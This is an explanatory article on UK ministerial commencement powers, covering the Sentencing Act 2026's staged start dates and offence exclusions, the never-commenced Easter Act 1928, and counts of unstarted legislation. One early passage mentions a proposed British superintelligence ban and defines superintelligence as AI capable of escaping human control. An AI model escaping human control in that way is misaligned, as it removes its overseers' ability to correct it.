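# Ministerial commencement powers and Westminster Acts never brought into force

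## How does a British Act of Parliament come into force?

In the United Kingdom, an Act of Parliament can be law and still have no legal effect. Once both Houses have passed it and the monarch has approved it, the Act appears on the statute book, but nobody has to obey it until the day it starts. Lawyers call that start commencement, or coming into force. Many Acts set no date for it and instead give a minister the power to choose the day, known as a commencement power. If no minister ever uses that power, the provisions it covers stay on the statute book without effect.

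The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, has never been brought into force. The rules on commencement also matter for a newer idea, a British ban on artificial superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities broadly enough to escape human control) that would start only when other countries adopted matching bans. The published draft of the bill that the campaign group ControlAI wrote, and that Alex Sobel MP took up in September 2026, contains no such condition. Whether a ban with that condition would bind later governments or just stay out of force depends first on how British Acts come into force.

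### From bill to Act

A bill is a draft law. For a government bill, a department decides on the policy and sends instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters, who write the text. According to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), there are around twice as many bids for a place in each session's programme as there are places. Departments therefore have good reason to take a place when they are offered one and settle the practical details, including the start date, later.

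The bill then goes through the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. In each House it has a formal first reading, a debate on its principles (second reading), a detailed examination in committee, a report stage and a third reading. If the Houses disagree about the wording, the bill passes back and forth between them until they agree on one text. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, then turns the bill into an Act.

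UK Parliament's glossary entry *Coming into force* explains that a measure may become law on one day but not operate in practice until later. *What is an act of Parliament?*, also from UK Parliament, uses the Sentencing Act 2026 as an example. The date in square brackets beneath the Act's long title, 22nd January 2026, is the date of Royal Assent. Five days later, the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, told prisoners and their families in *Sentencing Act receives Royal Assent* (2026) that most of the Act was not yet in force. Parliament's role largely ends at Royal Assent, and the government is then responsible for bringing the law into force.

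Anyone can use the official website of British statutes to check which stage a provision has reached. According to its note to the *Sentencing Act 2026*, the site marks text as "prospective" if the provision has never come into force or if a change to its wording has no start date yet.

### What a commencement clause can look like

The clause that sets when an Act comes into force usually appears at the very end of the bill, according to Erskine May's *Commencement*, part of the standard work on parliamentary procedure. The clause can take several forms, and a bill need not have one.

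Under section 4 of the Interpretation Act 1978, an Act comes into force at the beginning of the day it receives Royal Assent unless the Act itself provides otherwise. An Act that receives assent at four in the afternoon therefore counts as having been in force since midnight.

The simplest commencement clauses name a date. Section 26 of the 1978 Act, for example, brought the Act into force on 1 January 1979. Other clauses set a period after Royal Assent, most often two months. By convention, the main provisions of a government bill start at least two months after Royal Assent, unless there is a reason for haste, so that the people affected can find out what the new law requires. *Commencement Dates*, a passage in the official notes to the Education Act 2011, illustrates this practice. It describes one group of provisions starting on Royal Assent, another two months later and the rest when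 the Secretary of State chose. The corresponding note to a 2007 Act, *Commencement Date*, describes the same three groups and a fourth, which Welsh ministers could start separately for Wales.

The last of the groups in the 2011 Act is the one that matters most here. In its traditional wording, such a provision comes into force "on such day as the Secretary of State may by order appoint". Section 49 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* has "by regulations" in place of "by order", which is now the commoner form, though ministers and commentators still tend to speak of commencement orders. The change of word makes no difference to the power. What does matter is "may": the clause contains no deadline and no test that the minister must apply before choosing a day, or before not choosing one. (Judges have put some limits on that freedom, but they did not take them from the words of the clause.)

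Some Acts, including the Easter Act, require an Order in Council to bring them into force. The monarch formally makes the Order on the advice of ministers, so the decision is still the government's.

A clause can also tie commencement to an event. One of the Brexit-era *Amendments of the Sentencing Act 2020* brought certain paragraphs into force "on IP completion day, or, if later, on the commencement date". IP completion day was the end of the transition period after the United Kingdom left the European Union. No minister had to sign anything further when it arrived. The event was easy to use because another statute had already given it an exact date and hour. If an event is less definite, somebody has to judge whether it has happened.

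### Several start dates in one Act

An Act can come into force in stages. Under section 49(2) of the Sentencing Act, the minister may appoint different days "for different purposes or areas", so a section can begin in one region, or for one class of case, before another. A minister can also use a commencement power more than once, because section 12 of the 1978 Act allows the holder of a statutory power to use it from time to time, as occasion requires. The same section attaches the power to the office rather than the person, so today's Secretary of State may exercise a commencement power that Parliament gave to a predecessor of any party decades ago.

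A minister cannot use a power that is not yet in force, so drafters bring the section containing the commencement power into force on Royal Assent. Section 49(3) of the Sentencing Act does this for the whole of the Act's final Part, and for any other provision so far as it gives a power to make regulations, rules or an order.

Section 13 of the Interpretation Act 1978 lets ministers and others use powers in an Act that has passed but is not yet in force, even if the drafter forgot to provide for this. They may make regulations, appoint people, give notices or prescribe forms, but only as far as is "necessary or expedient" for bringing the Act into force or giving it full effect when it starts. For example, a minister could appoint the chair of a new regulator and approve its application forms months before the Act came into force, but the regulator could not fine anyone until then.

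The need for this kind of preparation is the main justification for letting ministers choose the day. According to the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026), a running commentary from a research charity that studies Parliament, governments often have to build administrative systems, write detailed regulations, set up new public bodies and find the money first. If a fixed date comes before the computer system or the inspectors are ready, people can be left with duties they have no means of performing. These are good reasons to delay commencement, but they don't justify never setting a date.

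### Why there is usually no vote

British Acts subject ministers' instruments to different degrees of parliamentary control. Some need affirmative approval, a vote in favour in both Houses. Others become law unless one House votes to annul them. Most commencement orders are of a third kind, which involves no proceedings in Parliament. Section 49(7) of the Sentencing Act requires only that the regulations "be made by statutory instrument", the standard form for law that ministers make under an Act. The start date becomes law when the minister signs the regulations.

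*The Sentencing Act 2026 (Commencement No. 3) Regulations 2026* show how little ceremony commencement involves. The heading gives the date they were made, 13 April 2026, but no date for laying them before Parliament. They were number C. 35 in that year's separate series for commencement instruments, which had reached C. 79 by early September.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that both Houses have already debated and approved the provisions, and that a vote on the start date would let either House reopen the argument, or let the Lords block a measure that the Commons had passed. Parliament can also object to the power itself while considering the bill. The Ministry of Justice's *Sentencing Bill 2025 Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) gave the Lords committee that examines such powers a reason for each new power to make delegated legislation and for the procedure attached to it.

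The defence is sound as long as the order only sets a date. It applies much less to a minister who declines to set one, because there is then no instrument to debate. In 2026 the defence also became harder to sustain for a different reason.

### The Sentencing Act 2026

The Sentencing Act was introduced on 2 September 2025, according to Westminster Brief's bill-tracking page *Sentencing Act 2026*, and received Royal Assent less than five months later. Its provisions came into force on at least six different dates. The table draws on section 49, Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when* and the Prison Reform Trust's guide for prisoners, *The Sentencing Act 2026* (2026).

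| Start | Provisions | Who fixed the day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | Sections 25 and 28, the final Part, powers to make regulations | Parliament, in the Act (day of passing) |
| 22 March 2026 | Thirteen sections and two schedules | Parliament, in the Act (two months) |
| 31 March 2026 | 56-day recalls to prison | Minister |
| 11 May 2026 | Annual report on prison capacity | Minister |
| 1 June 2026 | Easier ending of licences for people on indeterminate public protection sentences | Minister |
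| 1 October 2026 to 8 June 2027 | Earlier release points, in ten stages | Minister |

The change in the last row was the politically dangerous one. To relieve overcrowded prisons, the Act releases most people on ordinary fixed-length sentences after a third of the term, instead of 40% or half. For more serious sexual and violent offences, the release point falls from two thirds to half. The prisons minister, Lord Timpson, signed the fourth commencement order on 8 June 2026. Clinks, which supports charities working in criminal justice, told its members that the new model would start on 2 September.

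In July a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took office and within days announced a pause. The announcement had no legal effect. Lord Timpson's order still stood, and the provisions would have come into force on 2 September unless a further instrument had prevented it. On 30 July the Hansard Society thought the government might revoke the order.

It amended the order instead. On 4 August the Prime Minister's Office's *Rape, serious child sex and grooming offences barred from sentencing changes* (2026) announced that people serving sentences for these offences would not be released earlier, and that the first releases would move to October to give probation staff time to prepare. On 30 August its *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) added manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving and some older child sex offences to the exclusions. The amended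 timetable began on 1 October with sentences of less than 575 days and kept the nine later dates. Neilson's Howard League article, *Early release and the progression model*, cites official estimates that about 4,500 people then in prison would leave early over the ten stages and that the new exclusions had ruled out about 1,400.

Delaying a provision by a month is an ordinary use of a commencement power, but the exclusions are not. Parliament had set release points for whole classes of sentence, and ministers used commencement regulations to take named offences out of them. The new release points are in force for burglars, for example, but have no start date for people convicted of manslaughter. The likeliest legal basis for this is the phrase "different purposes" in section 49(2). The Hansard Society objected in *Prisoner release*, published on 22 September, that ministers normally use these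 powers to start a law, not to alter indefinitely what both Houses have agreed. It asked whether ministers who meant the exclusions to be permanent should have to return to Parliament for approval. That is a fair question, because the argument for having no vote assumed that the minister was deciding only when the law would start.

Moving the date also caused problems outside Westminster. The prison service had planned to stop routine release on home detention curfew, an older early-release scheme, on 2 September, because the new model would replace it. It made that change through policy rather than by commencing any part of the Act, and the Prison Reform Trust's September guide still gave 2 September for it, although the new model's start date had moved. Some prisoners could therefore expect to leave later than they had been told. Neilson reports that the summer's uncertainty made planning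 extremely difficult for prison staff. Pia Sinha, the Prison Reform Trust's chief executive, accepted that the exemptions were "politically understandable" but said that they had disrupted careful planning and reduced the number of prison places the Act would save (quoted in Hewson, 2026, *PRT comment*).

### Changing the date once an order exists

A minister can change the commencement date until it arrives. Under section 14 of the 1978 Act, a power to make regulations or orders normally includes an implied power to revoke, amend or replace them, "in the same manner and subject to the same conditions". Revoking a commencement order therefore normally requires a vote in Parliament only if making it did. Such changes are not rare. Neilson traces the ten release dates to statutory instrument 953 of 2026, and the next instrument, number 954, is *The Employment Rights Act 2025 (Commencement No.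 5 and Transitional Provisions) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, which changes the commencement arrangements for a different Act.

Revoking a commencement order after the commencement date would almost certainly not take the provision out of force, although this is an inference and not an express rule. Section 14 sets no cut-off for revocation. But section 49 lets the minister appoint the day on which a provision comes into force, and once that day has come there is nothing left to appoint. Taking a provision out of force amounts to repeal, which needs another Act or a power that Parliament has given for the purpose. Sections 16 and 23 of the 1978 Act support this reading, since under them revoking an instrument does not normally undo what it has already done.

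The instrument that sets the staged timetable for prisoners illustrates both halves of the rule. By early December 2026, three of its ten dates had passed. The Justice Secretary could still postpone the other seven with a signature. But the new release points for sentences of less than 1,163 days had already taken effect, and restoring the old ones would require new legislation.

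## Why has the Easter Act 1928 never come into force?

The Easter Act 1928 has never come into force because no government has made the Order in Council needed to start it. The Order also needs a vote in each House, whereas a minister could start most of the Sentencing Act with a signature. The official statute website still labels section 2 of the Easter Act "prospective" and notes that the power to appoint a starting date is "not exercised". The churches have never agreed on a fixed Easter, which is the usual explanation, but the Act does not require their agreement.

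### The case for a fixed Easter

Easter Day is the first Sunday after the full moon that falls on or after 21 March, so it can fall anywhere from 22 March to 25 April. The date of that full moon comes from tables that Pope Gregory XIII adopted in 1582, and it can differ from the date of the real one. Lord Desborough, who campaigned for years for a fixed Easter, told the House of Lords about a year when the tables put Easter on 1 April but the real full moon did not arrive in Rome until 2.46 that afternoon, after the morning's Easter Masses. His account of the campaign is in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, for 2 July 1928.

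The demand for a fixed Easter came from business. In 1920 Desborough chaired a congress of the British Empire's chambers of commerce that voted for one, and in 1923 a world congress in Rome, attended by 37 nations, did the same. The League of Nations then set up a committee with members from the Vatican, the Orthodox Church and the Church of England. All three churches told the committee that they had no dogmatic objection to a fixed Easter, but none offered to adopt one before the others did.

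Captain Bourne, the Conservative MP for Oxford, brought the question of a fixed Easter to the Commons on 17 February 1928 in a private member's bill, which is introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. He and his supporters made practical complaints about the movable date (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1928). School terms varied in length from year to year. A financial year could contain two Easters or none, which spoiled comparisons between years. Whitsun, the great holiday of the northern mill towns, moved with Easter, and Desborough had letters from bodies representing 800,000 cotton workers.

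Opponents objected that the bill would move Easter to wetter weekends. One of them found that about half an inch of rain had fallen at Kew over eight years of Easter weekends since the war, against 2.75 inches on the weekends that the bill would have chosen. The Meteorological Office then compared the two dates over a century of London weather. The actual Easter had been drier in 38 years and wetter in 36, and in the other 26 the dates coincided or the rainfall was the same.

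### Working out the date

Section 1 of the *Easter Act 1928* would make Easter Day "the first Sunday after the second Saturday in April", which always falls between 9 and 15 April. In 2026, the Act would have put Easter on 12 April, a week after the actual date of 5 April (LBC, 2026).

| Year | Second Saturday in April | Easter under the Act | Actual Easter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11 April | 12 April | 5 April |
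| 2027 | 10 April | 11 April | 28 March |
| 2029 | 14 April | 15 April | 1 April |

Counting from the second Saturday in April, rather than using the second Sunday, changes the date of Easter only when April begins on a Sunday, as it will in 2029. The second Sunday would then be 8 April, and Passion Sunday, two weeks earlier, would fall on 25 March, the Feast of the Annunciation. Bourne had heard that the church authorities wanted to avoid that clash, and counting from the second Saturday moves Easter a week later. Desborough's own reason was that many scholars dated the Crucifixion to 7 April, which would put the first Easter on 9 April.

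The new date would take effect in "the calendar year next but one" after commencement. If the Act came into force at any time in 2027, Easter would first move in 2029, and people would have between about fifteen and twenty-seven months' notice, depending on the month of commencement.

### How the commencement clause took shape

The commencement clause in the bill that Bourne introduced provided only for the King to make an Order in Council. It required no vote and did not mention any church. Bourne said that Britain could not fix Easter without regard to the rest of the world, since having a different Easter from France would be intolerably inconvenient. He wanted the Act in place so that the government could go back to the League of Nations and seek agreement, at least among the western European powers. A supporter who had taken part in years of chamber of commerce debates compared this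 to ratifying a convention on condition that other nations ratified it too.

Major Kindersley, an opponent of the bill, pointed out that both of its sponsors wanted agreement first, but their clause left the government free to act without it. Sir Henry Slesser, a Labour MP and lawyer who had moved the bill's rejection, thought the Order in Council made a bad bill worse. He said a new Easter might fall "like a bolt from the blue" under some later government.

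The Home Secretary, Sir William Joynson-Hicks, tried to reassure them by saying he would have no part in fixing Easter without "the full assent of the ecclesiastical authorities" and offering to add a parliamentary vote before any Order. But he wanted the Act passed first, arguing that it was no use asking other countries for their views unless Britain could say it was ready to act if they were. Slesser withdrew his motion. In a report now in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, a correspondent cabled from London the same day that even if the bill passed, Easter's date might keep changing "for many years".

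On 15 June 1928 Lord Hugh Cecil, MP for Oxford University, tried to turn the Home Secretary's promise into law. His amendment, recorded in that day's Hansard, would have prevented any Order until the Home Secretary certified that a fixed date was "generally acceptable to Christian people throughout Christendom" and that the Church of England's governing bodies approved of it.

Sir Vivian Henderson, the junior Home Office minister, gave two reasons for refusing. He said that there would be little point in negotiating with the churches if they knew they had a veto, and that Parliament, which had kept the final vote for itself, should not let anyone restrict its decision. Slesser replied to the second point that Parliament is free to attach conditions to a minister's power, and that it exercises its sovereignty just as much by imposing a condition as by declining to. He also doubted that the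 final vote was much of a safeguard, because it might come late in the evening with most members in bed and the party whips on.

The practical objections were harder to answer. Sir Alfred Hopkinson asked which churches would count, naming three in Scotland as well as the Baptists. Mr Tinker thought that with Cecil's amendment the Act might not start before 1950. Major Birchall, who had himself argued for a fixed Easter in the Church Assembly, called it a wrecking amendment in disguise. He said he wanted ministers to consult the churches, which was quite different from forbidding them to act without church support.

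Bourne offered to accept a milder amendment from Slesser, under which "regard shall be had" to any opinion that the churches officially expressed. Cecil withdrew his own amendment, which he said he had moved as a question of decency.

Slesser lost a different amendment that day, which would have let the Order name another date for Easter if the negotiations produced one. Its defeat still limits what the Act can do. Without the amendment, he said, a British minister who received a counter-offer would have to reply that Parliament would not let him accept it. Henderson preferred to negotiate from a single definite proposal, and the House agreed with him. Slesser ended by calling the bill "innocuous and largely impotent" and predicting that neither the churches nor other countries would ever agree to it.

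In the Lords, the Bishop of Southwark hoped the new words meant that Easter would not be fixed until the churches agreed. Three weeks later Lord Birkenhead, speaking for the government, rejected that reading. According to Hansard for 23 July 1928, he said ministers would have to consider the churches' views but would have no legal duty to accept them, because making an outside body's consent a legal condition would detract from Parliament's authority. If a government treated the churches unreasonably, either House could reject the resolution. The Archbishop of Canterbury accepted that the words gave no church a veto. The Lords replaced the list of named churches with "any Church or other Christian body", partly because the Commons had left out the Church of Scotland. The bill received Royal Assent on 3 August.

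### What section 2(2) requires

Under the final text, the minister must first have regard to "officially expressed" church opinions, before making even a draft of the Order. Bourne took this to mean that the minister must consider any views that arrived but need not seek out those of every sect. Slesser and Birkenhead both spoke as if ministers would have to seek them out. On either reading, a minister who has honestly considered an objection may reject it.

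Both Houses must then approve the draft Order by resolution. They may modify it if both agree to the same changes, which is unusual because Parliament can normally only accept or reject a minister's instrument. Lord Lexden, a Conservative peer, argued in a letter to The Times, reproduced on his website, that Parliament could use the Order to amend the Act's own provisions. The text hardly supports him, because the Houses may modify the draft, and the draft only fixes the day on which the Act starts. Slesser thought in 1928 that an Order changing the date of Easter would be beyond the minister's powers, which is why he moved the amendment that the Commons rejected.

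After both Houses approve the Order, it "may be made", so the government could still decide not to make it. Because both must approve, the Lords could block a fixed Easter that the Commons wanted. One MP offered this to Cecil as reassurance, since the Lords would always include bishops.

### Ministers and the churches since 1928

The Labour government that took office in 1929 began the talks Joynson-Hicks had promised. In February 1930 a Home Office minister told the Commons that the government was consulting the other European governments and could take no further step until they replied. Law & Religion UK's *The date of Easter* (2015) reprints his answer along with a 1932 speech by Archbishop Lang of Canterbury. Lang reported that some 300 Anglican bishops had unanimously favoured a fixed Easter in principle, but had also agreed unanimously that they could not consent to one without the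 other great churches. He thought the decision really lay with the Vatican. In *A Fixed Easter* (1932), The Spectator regretted the delay but saw no answer to the objection that different churches could not keep Easter on different days.

In 1938 the Vatican told the British government that it would have to call a General Council of the Church before it could agree to a fixed Easter, which the Pope was reluctant to do. In the same year an MP asked Sir Samuel Hoare, then Home Secretary, when the Act would start. Hoare replied, in Hansard's *Easter Act*, that "the political condition" was unchanged and the Act could not start until the religious communities agreed. This condition was political rather than legal, because the Act did not require their agreement.

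Between 1946 and 1951 Chuter Ede, Home Secretary in the post-war Labour government, became stricter about requiring the churches' agreement. In 1946 he told the Commons, according to Hansard, that nobody had made an Order because the churches had reached no general agreement. In a short debate recorded in Hansard for 25 March 1948, the MP Wilson Harris argued that the churches' opinion should have full weight but need not prevail. Ede partly agreed. He said that Britain could not act alone and that he had to respect "the tender consciences of other people", but that a single church's veto need not prevent the change if the mass of the people strongly demanded it. The Spectator's *A Fixed Easter* (1948) accepted that he could not reasonably go further, and urged headmasters and chambers of commerce to make their views known. Ede dropped the exception in a reply in Hansard for 1 February 1951,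 where he wrote that no Order "can be made" until the churches agreed.

Sir Richard Acland, a Labour MP, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill to amend the Act (Hansard, 20 March 1951). He recognised that the duty to consider the churches' views was the obstacle, and he wanted to bring the Act into force without it. The bill got a first reading but never became law.

Later ministers kept the condition but changed its terms. R. A. Butler required the "general body of Christian opinion" to favour a fixed Easter (Hansard, 21 February 1957). The test became agreement between the major churches (Hansard, 27 June 1972), and then their "full concurrence" (Hansard, 20 October 1976). While the Vatican was still refusing to agree, a government might have met Butler's test but could not have met the 1976 one.

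Hansard's index lists 29 occasions between 1961 and 1994 when an item under the Act's name, or under "A Fixed Easter", came up in the Lords, with at least one in every year from 1972 to 1981. In the sharpest exchange, recorded in Hansard for 21 April 1975, Lord Merthyr told the minister, Lord Harris of Greenwich, that there was "not a word in the Act" about obtaining the churches' agreement. Harris conceded that Merthyr had quoted the Act accurately, but said the Home Secretary still did not think it right to move without the support of "an overwhelming number of Churches in this country". Merthyr then asked for a separate April holiday instead, and Harris refused that too.

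In 1999 the Earl of Dartmouth tried to take the decision away from ministers with the Easter Act 1928 (Commencement) Bill. The Bishop of Oxford said the churches were by then working towards a date shared by eastern and western Christians, which would be "common but not a fixed date" (Hansard, 11 March 1999). Under proposals from a meeting in Syria in 1997, Easter would still follow the spring full moon, and astronomers would supply the timings using the meridian of Jerusalem. The churches wished to keep Easter's link with Passover, which a fixed Sunday would weaken. Lord Hoyle, for the government, said that bringing the 1928 Act into force would not help those talks, and the bill went no further than its second reading.

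The talks returned to the news in January 2016, when the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, announced that Anglican leaders would join Catholic, Coptic and Orthodox leaders in seeking a common date. He hoped for a change within five to ten years. In 2026 the western churches celebrated Easter on 5 April and the Orthodox on 12 April, the date Easter would have fallen on under the 1928 Act.

Ministers' answers have changed little. In March 2015 Jo Swinson quoted the duty to have regard to church opinion and added that there was "no indication that the Churches are keen" on the Act's date. In 2022 Paul Scully wrote that businesses and schools would benefit from a fixed date, but that setting one would not be suitable "without input and agreement" from the churches. The National Secular Society's *Minister* (2022), which reports his letter, complains that the government is waiting for the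 end of "the longest running disagreement in Christendom". The Act requires ministers to consider the churches' input, but Scully's predecessors had added the need for agreement.

Parallel Parliament's *Easter Act 1928* (2026) records the latest statement, an answer Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave on 13 April 2026 for the Department for Business and Trade, which is now responsible for the Act. The department has no plans to commence the Act but keeps the matter under review, including whether the churches agree on a fixed date.

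### How a duty to consult became a veto

Many accounts blame the Act's wording for the delay. Who Runs Britain's *What happened to the Easter Act, 1928?*, from a University of Lincoln blog, attributes the whole delay to the final proviso in section 2(2), although it also notes that the drafters took care not to bind the government to the churches' views. The order of events in 1928 makes that explanation doubtful. In February, Joynson-Hicks promised to wait for the churches' full assent, though the bill did not then mention any church. The proviso was added in June, after its supporters had rejected a binding version. Without the proviso, the promise would still have stood and ministers would have faced the same bishops.

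The promise has lasted because ministers can keep it by doing nothing. In 1928 MPs worried that a Home Secretary might bring the Act into force too soon, so they gave each House a vote to stop him. They made no provision for a Home Secretary who never brought it into force. Neither House can vote on a draft Order until a minister produces one, so a backbencher who wants the Act to start can only ask a question or introduce another bill.

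The churches' positions made it even harder to bring the Act into force, because each main church's position depended on another's. Lord Manton told the Lords in 1999 that a civil servant had once explained to a royal commission on racing that the Church of England would accept a fixed Easter if Rome did, and that Rome would accept one if the Greek and Russian Orthodox did. According to the civil servant, those two had never agreed on anything. The story is a little unfair to Rome, which had reasons of its own, but it describes the deadlock well enough. Several churches could support the change in principle for decades without any of them giving consent that a minister could act on.

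There is a good case that ministers were right to wait. Slesser dropped his motion to reject the bill after hearing the Home Secretary's assurances, so those assurances helped get the Act through. More important, the Act would change Easter Day itself, rather than simply create a spring bank holiday, because it rewrites the tables that Parliament enacted in 1750. If Britain alone brought it into force, the Church of England and the Roman Catholic Church would probably go on celebrating Easter on the same date as their members abroad, as the Bishop of Oxford warned. In 2027, the legal Easter would then fall on 11 April and the churches' Easter on 28 March. Good Friday services would fall on an ordinary working day, and families would have to choose which Easter to travel for.

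The benefit of fixing the date of Easter is modest. Hoyle pointed out in 1999 that anyone could look up the date as far ahead as 2040, which answers most of the complaints about planning, though it does not help a school with a very short spring term. A government that wants a regular April holiday could also legislate for one without fixing Easter, as Merthyr suggested.

Ministers' refusal to bring the Act into force has been reasonable on its merits for most of the Act's 98 years. Their argument has been weaker when they presented this choice as a legal bar, as Ede did in 1951. A minister who favoured a fixed Easter could consider every official church objection, reject them all and put a draft Order before Parliament, and the two Houses would then decide.

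## How much British legislation has never been brought into force, and why?

No British government department keeps a full count of the legislation that has never come into force. The most recent estimate is that about 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 have at least one provision that has never fully come into force. Few resemble the Easter Act, the whole of which is still waiting to be brought into force. More often, ministers have brought most of an Act into force and left out a section or two because money ran short, a new government disliked the policy, the scheme proved hard to run or somebody found a mistake in the text.

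### What each count measures

In November 1977 an MP asked how many recent Acts had sections still waiting for a commencement order. Michael Foot, then Leader of the Commons, replied that no central record existed and that compiling one would cost too much (Hansard, 1977). Three months later the Lord Chancellor said the same about Acts passed between March 1974 and the end of 1976 (Hansard, 1978). Margaret Thatcher also declined, because of the cost, to list the sections of Acts going back to 1960 that were not yet in force (Hansard, 1983).

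In June 1993, Lord Mackay, then Lord Chancellor, told a peer that he believed about 120 Acts passed since the start of 1920 were not yet fully in force (Hansard, 1993). He also said that identifying them accurately would cost too much, so the figure is an informed guess.

The most careful count is in *Bringing Acts of Parliament into Force* (Cm 3595), a government paper that ministers presented to Parliament in 1997. A Lords committee had asked for an annual report listing every provision that was neither repealed nor in force, with reasons for each delay, but the paper covered only the Acts of May 1979 to December 1992. Of the 810 Acts passed in that period, 69 (8.5%) were still not completely in force in March 1997, according to Lord Nathan, who opened a debate on the paper that July (Hansard, 1997).

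The minister who replied to him, Lord McIntosh of Haringey, said that a public database of statutes would be ready in 1999 and promised a second paper if it was late. The database opened to the public in December 2006. In January 2001, when another MP asked how many older Acts had sections not yet in force, a minister replied that finding out would cost too much (Hansard, 2001).

In June 2010 Lord McNally, a justice minister, produced a list covering Acts passed since 1997. Lord Norton of Louth, a Conservative peer and professor of government, found 147 Acts on it with at least one section or schedule that ministers had not brought into force. He gave the Lords that total in November 2013, in a debate recorded in Hansard (2013), when the list was more than three years old. A later speaker in the debate wrongly gave the starting year as 1977, and a blog post from the same month, *Legislation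 in limbo* (2013), makes the same mistake. The error makes the list appear to cover thirty-three years of legislation instead of thirteen.

The figure of 480 has the least certain origin. The Hansard Society attributes it to a 2022 estimate by the House of Lords Library. Norton (2022) had already told the Lords on 6 January that year, in the speech *Legislation*, that there were "over 480" such Acts, and credited only "one study". Neither account gives the method, and their wording differs in a way that could change the total. Norton spoke of sections "not yet commenced", which suggests provisions still on the statute book. The Hansard Society described provisions "never" brought fully into force, which could also include provisions that Parliament had since repealed.

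| Date of count | Acts covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1920 to 1993 | Acts not fully in force (a minister's estimate) | About 120 |
| March 1997 | May 1979 to December 1992 | Acts not fully in force | 69 of 810 |
| June 2010 | 1997 to 2010 | Acts with an unstarted section or schedule | 147 |
| 2022 | 1960 to 2020 | Acts with an unstarted provision | About 480 |

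Ministers have not produced a total since 2010. In January 2018 a peer asked why the government could supply the data for 1997 to 2010 but not for later years. Lord Young of Cookham replied, in UK Parliament's *Acts* (2018), that the Cabinet Office held no central list and that officials would write a note for the libraries of both Houses. In December 2023 the Cabinet Office gave a similar reply, recorded by UK Parliament, to a request for every section unstarted since May 2010, and referred the questioner to the official statute website. The website is not much help in finding a total, because a count of its "prospective" labels would also include unstarted changes of wording.

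Peers tried again in the spring of 2026, asking how ministers made sure that departments kept provisions not yet in force under review, as the courts require. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent answered in UK Parliament's *Legislation* (2026) that monitoring, reporting and guidance were matters for each department. A month later a peer asked how many Acts and provisions were affected and how they were distributed between departments. Baroness Anderson's one-sentence reply, in UK Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), gave no figures and again left the matter to departments.

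The departments were only a little more forthcoming. In UK Parliament's *Ministry of Justice* (2026), the justice ministry said that teams review past Acts in light of "operational readiness" and "wider priorities". The health department said in UK Parliament's *Health Services and Social Services* (2026) that its policy teams keep commencement under review.

### Why the totals do not show a trend

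In date order, the totals are 120, 69, 147 and 480. These figures can't show that governments now abandon far more legislation than they used to, although that may be true.

The 1997 and 2010 counts are the easiest to compare, since each covers roughly thirteen years of Acts. The apparent rate doubled, from about five affected Acts for each year of legislation to about eleven, but ministers had had much less time to bring the newest Acts on the 2010 list into force. By March 1997 even the newest Act in the government's paper was more than four years old. The 2010 list included Acts that Parliament had passed only weeks earlier, in the rush before that year's general election. The Equality Act 2010 became law in April and most of it started in October, so in June the delay was still normal. Nathan predicted in 1997 that, for this reason, a list for the years after 1992 would show a higher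 percentage.

These totals can also fall, because an Act drops off the list when a minister brings its last outstanding provision into force or Parliament repeals it. A count taken in 1993 therefore misses any Act from the 1920s that came into force after thirty years. The length of Acts also affects the total. Parliament now passes fewer Acts than it did in the 1960s, but they are longer, and an Act of 200 sections is more likely than an Act of ten to contain one that has not been brought into force.

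If Parliament had passed about 60 Acts a year throughout 1960 to 2020, as it did in the 1980s, 480 would be roughly 13% of the total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Parliament has passed fewer Acts a year since the 1980s. Even 13% is well above the 8.5% in the 1997 paper, but the 2022 estimate also includes Acts that were little more than a year old.

Lord Gardiner of Kimble, replying for the government in 2013, said that ministers fail to bring only "a very small proportion" of legislation into force within two or three years. He gave no figure. His statement is compatible with all the counts, because he was talking about legislation as a whole and they include every Act with any provision not in force. An Act with 199 of its 200 sections in force adds one to the total of 480 but almost nothing to Gardiner's proportion.

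### Whole Acts and missing sections

Acts that have not come into force at all are much rarer, and most of them are new. In November 1995 a minister listed ten Acts passed since 1979 that had neither come into force nor received a fixed start date (Hansard, *Acts of Parliament*, 1995). Six dated from 1995, and one of these, the Landlord and Tenant (Covenants) Act 1995, came into force two months after the minister's answer.

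Norton found only one Act on the 2010 list with no part in force. According to *Legislation in limbo*, there had been two, but ministers had since brought the Mortgage Repossessions (Protection of Tenants etc) Act 2010 into force. The other, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, has since come into force as well. A whole Act left out of force for most of a century, like the Easter Act, is very unusual.

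Usually, only some sections of an Act have not been brought into force. McIntosh told the Lords in 1997 that most of the Acts in the government's paper had only one or two such sections, and he thought the record "not that bad". Norton disputed that sort of reassurance in 2013. The 147 Acts he cited included major ones with several parts not in force, and in one of them ministers had left 45 sections and seven schedules wholly or partly uncommenced.

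Counting sections doesn't settle that disagreement, because a single section can contain an Act's best-known policy. The lifetime cap on what anyone in England must pay for social care depends on one section of the Care Act 2014. Counting sections gives it the same weight as a minor technical amendment.

### Why ministers leave provisions unstarted

The government's 1997 paper attributed some delays to events after an Act had passed, such as the progress of an international convention or a worsening economy. McIntosh also cited consultation and the usual need for preparation and money. Nathan objected that every Act runs the risk that circumstances will change, and that none of the reasons in the paper justified a commencement power with no time limit.

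**Cost** has kept the care cap out of force for more than a decade. Section 15 of the Care Act would stop a council charging a person for care once the cost of meeting that person's eligible needs reached a set limit. Governments have announced four start dates for it: April 2016, April 2020, October 2023 and October 2025. Ministers postponed the scheme in 2015, when councils were warning that they could barely fund the care they already provided, and dropped it in 2017. Boris Johnson's government revived it in 2021, raising the limit from the original £72,000 to £86,000, and its successor delayed it again. In July 2024 the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cancelled it as part of a package of spending cuts and estimated that this would save about £1 billion by the end of the following financial year.

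Section 15 was still not in force in July 2026, when the Hansard Society noted that social care was again a subject of political debate. Ministers who wanted a cap might still be able to bring the section into force without a new Act.

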